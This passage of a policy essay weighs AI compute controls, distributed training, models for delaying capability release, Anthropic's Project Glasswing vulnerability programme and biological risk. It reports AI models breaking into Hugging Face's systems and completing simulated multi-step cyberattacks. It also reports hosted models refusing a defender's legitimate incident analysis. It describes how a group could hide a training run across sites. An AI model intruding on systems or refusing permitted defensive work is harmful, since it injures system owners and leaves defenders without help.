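In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a stricter rule. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, find out who really owned them, and report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large model that could help with hacking. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, and President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement on his first day back.

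The export rule of November 2026 fills part of the gap by requiring a check on where an overseas data center's big customers are based. But like the earlier chip controls, it restricts customers by country, so it would miss a front company in London or an American cult. China has required internet companies to verify their customers' identities since 2017, but a front company with real directors could pass that check.

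A better check would resemble what banks do for large deposits. Before renting out, say, 500 or more chips for a month, a cloud company would ask who owned the customer, where its money came from and what it planned to train. A $10 million run on 1,700 chips would be well above that threshold, and a new customer with a vague answer would stand out. The rule would be a small burden on honest customers, since few of them rent on that scale. A customer could try to avoid it by placing ten small orders with ten companies, but that would only help if the ten clusters could train one model together.

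### Training over the internet

Training can be split across separate sites, up to a point. The difficulty is communication between them. In ordinary training, the chips combine their corrections to the weights after every step, often every few seconds. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the corrections total 144 gigabytes, which would take more than three hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. If the sites also compress what they send a hundredfold, each exchange takes about two minutes.

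The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. For INTELLECT-2, in May 2025, it applied reinforcement learning over the internet to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pretraining because machines can attempt tasks separately and send back only the results, but Prime Intellect relied on Alibaba for the pretraining.

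The Templar project went further with Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It appeared in March 2026, and its pretraining run was then the largest that scattered participants had completed over the internet. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is about 1/200 of 10^26 and a quarter of what South Korea's A.X K1 took. The model scored close to Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023.

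Training INTELLECT-1 had taken about 6 × 10^22 operations, so the record for training over the internet grew eightfold in roughly 16 months, or nearly fivefold a year. Frontier runs have been growing at about the same rate. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but from these two, internet training does not appear to be catching up.

Training across many sites doesn't save much money either. The compute for Covenant-72B would have cost about $1 million or less to rent in one place. But it might help a secretive group hide its training. The group could put 1,700 chips in 20 buildings, 85 to a building, or spread them over 20 cloud accounts. It would have to run this network itself, because Templar's participants are strangers who can see the model they are training. Each site would also need to hold the whole model. Training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 72 billion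 parameters need about 1.2 terabytes, the memory of 15 H100s.

Inspectors who looked only for big data centers would miss such a network. But splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and a register of chip sales would still show that somebody had bought 1,700. A frontier run would need 29,000 or more, and a buyer trying to hide that purchase in small orders would have to place a great many without anyone connecting them.

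### Networks and the reach of law

In the reply to Chan, Qi Haotian objects to a simple divide between states and everyone else because AI development is a network. Models, data, cloud services and skilled people all cross borders, so promises between governments will not be enough. Qi wants companies, research institutions and international organisations to take part, much as laboratories and private bodies help health authorities spot outbreaks early.

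DeepSeek fits this description well. A hedge fund built it with American chips, a state fund now has voting rights in the company, and anyone can download its weights. MiniMax has trained on rented machines and, according to Anthropic, collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its models on. An agreement that bound only the American and Chinese governments would not affect most of these connections unless both governments also imposed its terms on their companies.

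Some companies are also discussing limits without waiting for governments. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own figures, which he published with some reasons why loss alone would be a poor measure. Such promises bind only the companies that make them, but no treaty between states has progressed as far.

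The best reply to Qi is that these companies are still subject to the law. The nuclear controls that Zheng Lefeng describes made governments regulate the institutions, businesses and people under their jurisdiction. The same method works on an AI company, as the June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed within hours. It works badly on a terrorist group because there is no licence to revoke or office to inspect.

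However, a law covers only what lawmakers thought to include. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it described the threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that threshold. Since June the company has proposed 10^25, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). A terrorist group seems very unlikely to lobby for a rule that would cover more of its own work.

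Qi's networks can even help governments enforce the law. A government that can't find a terrorist group can still give orders to the companies the group depends on, such as its cloud provider, chip dealer or bank. The government loses most of that leverage when the group runs a downloaded model on a few machines it already owns.

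## What delay is worth, and to whom

Controls on AI rarely keep a capability from anyone for good, but they delay some people far longer than others. If a company withholds a dangerous model, a government with its own laboratories might wait a few months for an equivalent, and a terrorist group might wait years. A small hospital that wants the model to check its network for weaknesses also has to wait. Whether the delay makes anybody safer depends on who waits longest and on what defenders do with the time.

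### How long each actor waits

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns this into a simple mathematical model. A company has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and decides whether to release it. Until it does, everyone else looks for a substitute, meaning any other model good enough for the same purpose. They can get one by any of the usual routes, from training to downloading.

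Each actor finds a substitute at a constant rate of *λ* per year, so its average wait is 1/*λ* years. The chance that it has found one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*λt*). Releasing the model raises that chance to 1 immediately. If the model's usefulness to the actor is *q*, release therefore adds

*q* × e^(−*λt*)

to the actor's expected capability at time *t*. An actor that finds substitutes quickly gains little from a release, and so loses little when the company withholds the model.

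Commey does not give rates for particular states or terrorist groups, so the rates in this table are only illustrative. The table uses *q* = 1 and a horizon of one year. The cult's average wait of two years is roughly how long it would take for the cost of training a capability to fall from $500 million to $10 million if the compute required fell sixfold each year.

| Actor | Rate (*λ*) | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | What release adds |
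|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with its own AI programme | 2 | 6 months | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Wealthy cult | 0.5 | 2 years | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary terrorist group | 0.1 | 10 years | 0.10 | 0.90 |

On these numbers, the terrorist group loses more than six times as much as the state when the model is withheld, which is the usual argument for drawing a line between them. But all three actors fall on one smooth curve, with the cult near the middle, a little closer to the terrorist group.

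The group's ten-year wait also assumes that nobody else publishes a comparable model. Commey's model adds together the rates of separate routes. If other developers take six months on average to publish an equivalent, which is about the lag in hacking, everyone's rate rises by 2 per year. Release then adds 0.02 for the state, 0.08 for the cult and 0.12 for the group. Withholding still makes the most difference to the group, but that difference has fallen from 0.90 to 0.12, so one company's restraint is worth much less when its competitors publish.

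Differences in usefulness can also change who gains more from a model's release. A state has staff and chips that let it do more with a model than a small group can. If the model were seven times as useful to the state as to the group, release would add about 0.95 to the state's capability, slightly more than the group gains. Whether this is a reason to withhold the model depends on whether threats deter the state from using it.

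### When withholding hurts the defenders

Commey focuses mainly on a different comparison, between "sophisticated adversaries" and "distributed defenders". The adversaries include state agencies, organised criminals and well-funded competitors. The defenders are the many people and organisations that maintain software and run networks, often with little money.

To compare them, he adds up the time that each side can expect to have a substitute while the company withholds its model, giving less weight to later years. If *ρ* is the yearly discount rate, the total is

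*λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*))

This total rises with *λ*, so withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if, and only if, adversaries find substitutes faster. In Commey's baseline case, adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. With a discount rate of 0.35, the formula gives adversaries an advantage of about 0.18 years, or two months.

This is almost a tautology, and Commey describes such results as elementary. But it shows what a company would have to measure before claiming that withholding a model favours defenders.

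In at least one case, a control hindered a defender. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the response team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. It first tried commercial hosted models, which refused because the requests contained real attack code. The team then finished the work with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey treats the case cautiously, since nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long they last. Still, the defenders coped because somebody had published a model that attackers could use too.

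In the model, the case for withholding an AI system is weakest when the adversary is a state that already has a substitute, because the state loses nothing while defenders go without. China is in roughly this position for most capabilities, so the case for withholding a system has to rest largely on denying it to other adversaries.

Commey classes many of those people as "opportunistic" attackers, who would use a public model but have almost no way to find a substitute for a withheld one. Their *λ* is close to zero, so a release gives them nearly the full value of the model. Most terrorist groups are probably closer to this class than to the sophisticated adversaries. Withholding a model may still be right, even if it gives spies an advantage over hospitals, because of what these attackers would do with it.

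### Giving defenders a head start

A company can also let selected defenders use the model first and publish it later. This gives them a useful head start only if they deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate *μ*, adversaries find substitutes at rate *λ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance of this is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

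The fraction is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

In an example from Commey, defenders take two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and adversaries three months (*λ* = 4), so a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. Keeping the model private forever would barely raise this, to one in nine, because the adversaries have usually won long before the year is up. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the success rate to about 20%.

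At his baseline rates, defenders take about five months on average to deploy (*μ* = 2.5) and adversaries just over a year (*λ* = 0.95). A one-year window then succeeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 18% for a one-month window, since even quick defenders rarely finish within a month.

These figures describe one representative defender. A real attacker can choose among thousands of organisations and needs only one that has not finished, so a 70% chance is less reassuring than it sounds.

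### Which policy does best

Commey also scores four release policies by their overall effect on society, counting both the benefits of wide access and the harm from attacks. Higher scores are better. He repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of assumptions about 13 inputs, such as the amount of opportunistic misuse and how fast defenders work.

| Policy | Score in the baseline case | Share of the 2,048 combinations in which it does best |
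|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then publish with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares are not probabilities, because Commey spread the combinations evenly over ranges he chose to illustrate how the inputs interact, not ranges estimated from data. Controlled access did best in only 7.7% of cases when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. Some wins were also very small, with the defender-first policy leading by less than 0.01 in 118 of its 642 wins.

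Controlled access does best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. Faster sophisticated adversaries have a smaller effect, reducing the share from 25.3% to 12.9%. In this model, the case for keeping weights private depends more on people who can't get the AI another way than on states that can. This fits the argument for denying terrorists, though Commey's choice of ranges affects these figures too.

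The model has other limits. It holds each actor's rate constant, but the rate for a group that wants a fixed capability should rise as training gets cheaper. A group's rate might be 0.1 this year and much higher in three years. The model also assumes that selected defenders never leak what they receive and that substitutes are either adequate or useless.

The discount rate is also high. At 0.35 a year, a harm two years from now counts half as much as the same harm today. Postponing an attack therefore counts as a benefit in the model even if nobody uses the extra time to prepare. Someone who thinks a pandemic in 2028 would be as bad as one now should value the delay itself less and what defenders do with it more.

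### Preparing before a capability spreads

Toner argues against permanent nonproliferation because the cost of training keeps falling. She wants governments to treat the period before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer, when they would know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and could prepare for it. For hacking, she suggests helping operators of power grids and similar systems improve their security, paying for defensive tools built on the best models, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and that these suggestions are only a sketch.

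Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a new capability, as many already do by keeping their best models private. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so preparation starts sooner. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the verge of it.

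Suppose a defence takes *D* years to build and the capability spreads *L* years after people recognise the threat. If work on the defence starts as soon as they recognise it, and *D* is larger than *L*, society is vulnerable for *D* − *L* years. Later release and earlier forecasting both shorten this period by increasing *L*. But if nobody starts work until the capability has spread, society is vulnerable for the full *D* years, however long the delay was.

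Toner is not confident that this will work. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she does not "particularly like our chances". A new technique might also suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more systematic account of what preparation involves. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing who has it. Adaptation can make attacks harder or riskier to attempt, stop them from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. If terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, for example, governments can get better at detecting intruders, grid operators can use AI to find and fix weaknesses, and hospitals can keep backup generators.

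They want governments and companies to repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked. They also recommend releasing frontier models in stages to gain time for this. Their plan combines adaptation with delay, which is sensible because backup generators help against any attacker and delay gives hospitals time to install them.

In an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give resilience a larger role. They think nonproliferation can provide a delay of a few months at most, since open-weight models follow the frontier so closely. For a longer delay, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even ordinary access to hosted ones, and tighten the rules as capabilities advanced. Society would then rely on a single barrier, which could suddenly disappear if a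 breakthrough made training much cheaper.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that automatically searches other software for flaws. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, yet they have become a standard part of defence. Defenders can use them more effectively than attackers because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

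The precedent applies well to tools that find flaws, but less well to models that can also carry out an attack. A flaw-finding program leaves the attacker a lot of skilled work, while Kimi K3 once completed a simulated 32-step attack by itself.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have done so little of what they recommend. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they say the US federal government is not known for being good at this. Issuing an order to a few AI companies is much easier. The explanation is fair, but it weakens their case. If Washington cannot organise better defences in normal times, it may not manage it in a few months either, and then even a short delay is more valuable than they suggest.

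They say that some restrictions could be useful, because testing models before release could give defenders more time and limits on access might help in the short run.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has tried giving defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws that software developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

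Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

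The partners did not have long before a rival caught up. On 30 April, only 23 days after the announcement, Willison (2026) pointed out that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview and that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests of hacking ability might have suggested a longer wait. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it six times and GPT-5.5 three times, so Anthropic kept some lead.

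Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, about two months after the window opened. If Fable 5's safeguards flag a request as hacking, it passes the request to a weaker model. Glasswing partners could use Fable 5 without those safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Fable 5 ended the window completely, because their developers could still block requests and ban customers. A downloadable model of the same ability would end it. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models it had tested only matched closed models from before Mythos Preview. If the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch AI reported in October holds, an open-weight equivalent would arrive in about October or November 2026.

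### What defenders fixed in seven months

Companies that used the model on their own software seem to have benefited. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It did not say how many they had fixed, but Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers. They had patched 75. The number was low partly because many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

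The total had not improved much by November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes in the previous eight weeks.

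The 217 fixes are only 0.6% of all the findings, but that figure is too harsh, because Anthropic had not yet checked or published most of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 5,276 of the published findings were real and distinct. The fixes are about 4% of those. At Commey's baseline rate, a defender would have had a 77% chance of deploying a fix within seven months.

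The true share of flaws fixed is probably higher than 4%. Many of the 5,276 entries were only a few weeks old, and VulnCheck itself found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the standard public catalogue, about twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. The ledger also seems to omit fixes partners made to their own code. But only a very large undercount would put open-source maintainers near Commey's baseline.

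Some of the reports may not have needed a fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. Anthropic, however, puts the share of genuine findings at 94.2%. One carefully maintained project cannot settle how many reports were genuine, but it shows that a flood of reports can use up the time maintainers need for patching.

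Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that the fixes came in time, since flaws often enter the catalogue only once a patch is ready. The count doesn't cover attacks on the thousands of flaws that nobody has published.

The most encouraging result in Anthropic's update came from Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that any business could buy. Companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. These companies had staff whose job was to fix that code, which many open-source projects lack. This suggests paying for more maintainers would help open-source software more than keeping the next model private for another few months.

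Anthropic had a commercial interest as well. After the free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for a model that few others could use. Commey points out that a company can profit from restricting access whether or not the restriction improves security, so a developer's judgement of how long the window should be is not very reliable. Rivals that publish their weights have commercial motives too, since a popular free model can become an industry standard while other people are harmed by its misuse.

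### Harms with no patch

It is easier to adapt to software threats than to biological ones. A programmer can write one fix and send it to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine needs clinical trials, factories and people to give the injections. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and much of the world waited longer to get them. If a new pathogen started spreading, a six-month buffer would end before a vaccine was available.

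The best reply to people who would rely mainly on resilience is that some harm can't be repaired. Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them, and that a threat left unchecked even briefly could do permanent damage. A company can usually restore its files after a cyberattack, but nobody can undo the deaths from a pandemic.

Anthropic was more cautious about biology than about hacking when it released Fable 5. The model passes most biology and chemistry requests, including many harmless ones, to a weaker model. Anthropic explained that it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. In one test, its models outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use this virus for gene therapy, but a similar skill could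 help someone design a dangerous one.

Giving defenders a head start is also harder in biology. The Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview to find a software flaw and then begin fixing it. A biologist who uses a model to find a way to make a virus more contagious has learned something dangerous but may be no closer to a treatment. Anthropic planned to let a small number of researchers use Fable 5 without the biology safeguards, mainly to develop medicines, but that work will take much longer than patching a browser.

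Some biological defences, however, can be ready before a vaccine. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and Aum Shinrikyo failed to overcome these obstacles for years despite its money. Governments can already require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, whatever models exist. They can also stockpile masks, which work against diseases that nobody has yet identified. The claim that no defence will be ready in time is much stronger for vaccines and treatments against a new disease than for screening and protective equipment.

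Delay can be valuable even if it ends before defences are ready. Suppose that good protection against engineered pathogens takes five years to build, and the capability to make them spreads in six months. Society would be vulnerable for four and a half years. Another two years of delay would reduce this to two and a half, if work on defences continued. Two more years could matter much less for hacking if companies can fix most of their serious flaws within months. This favours the narrow ban that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose on publishing models that match expert virologists, even if it would hold for only a few years.
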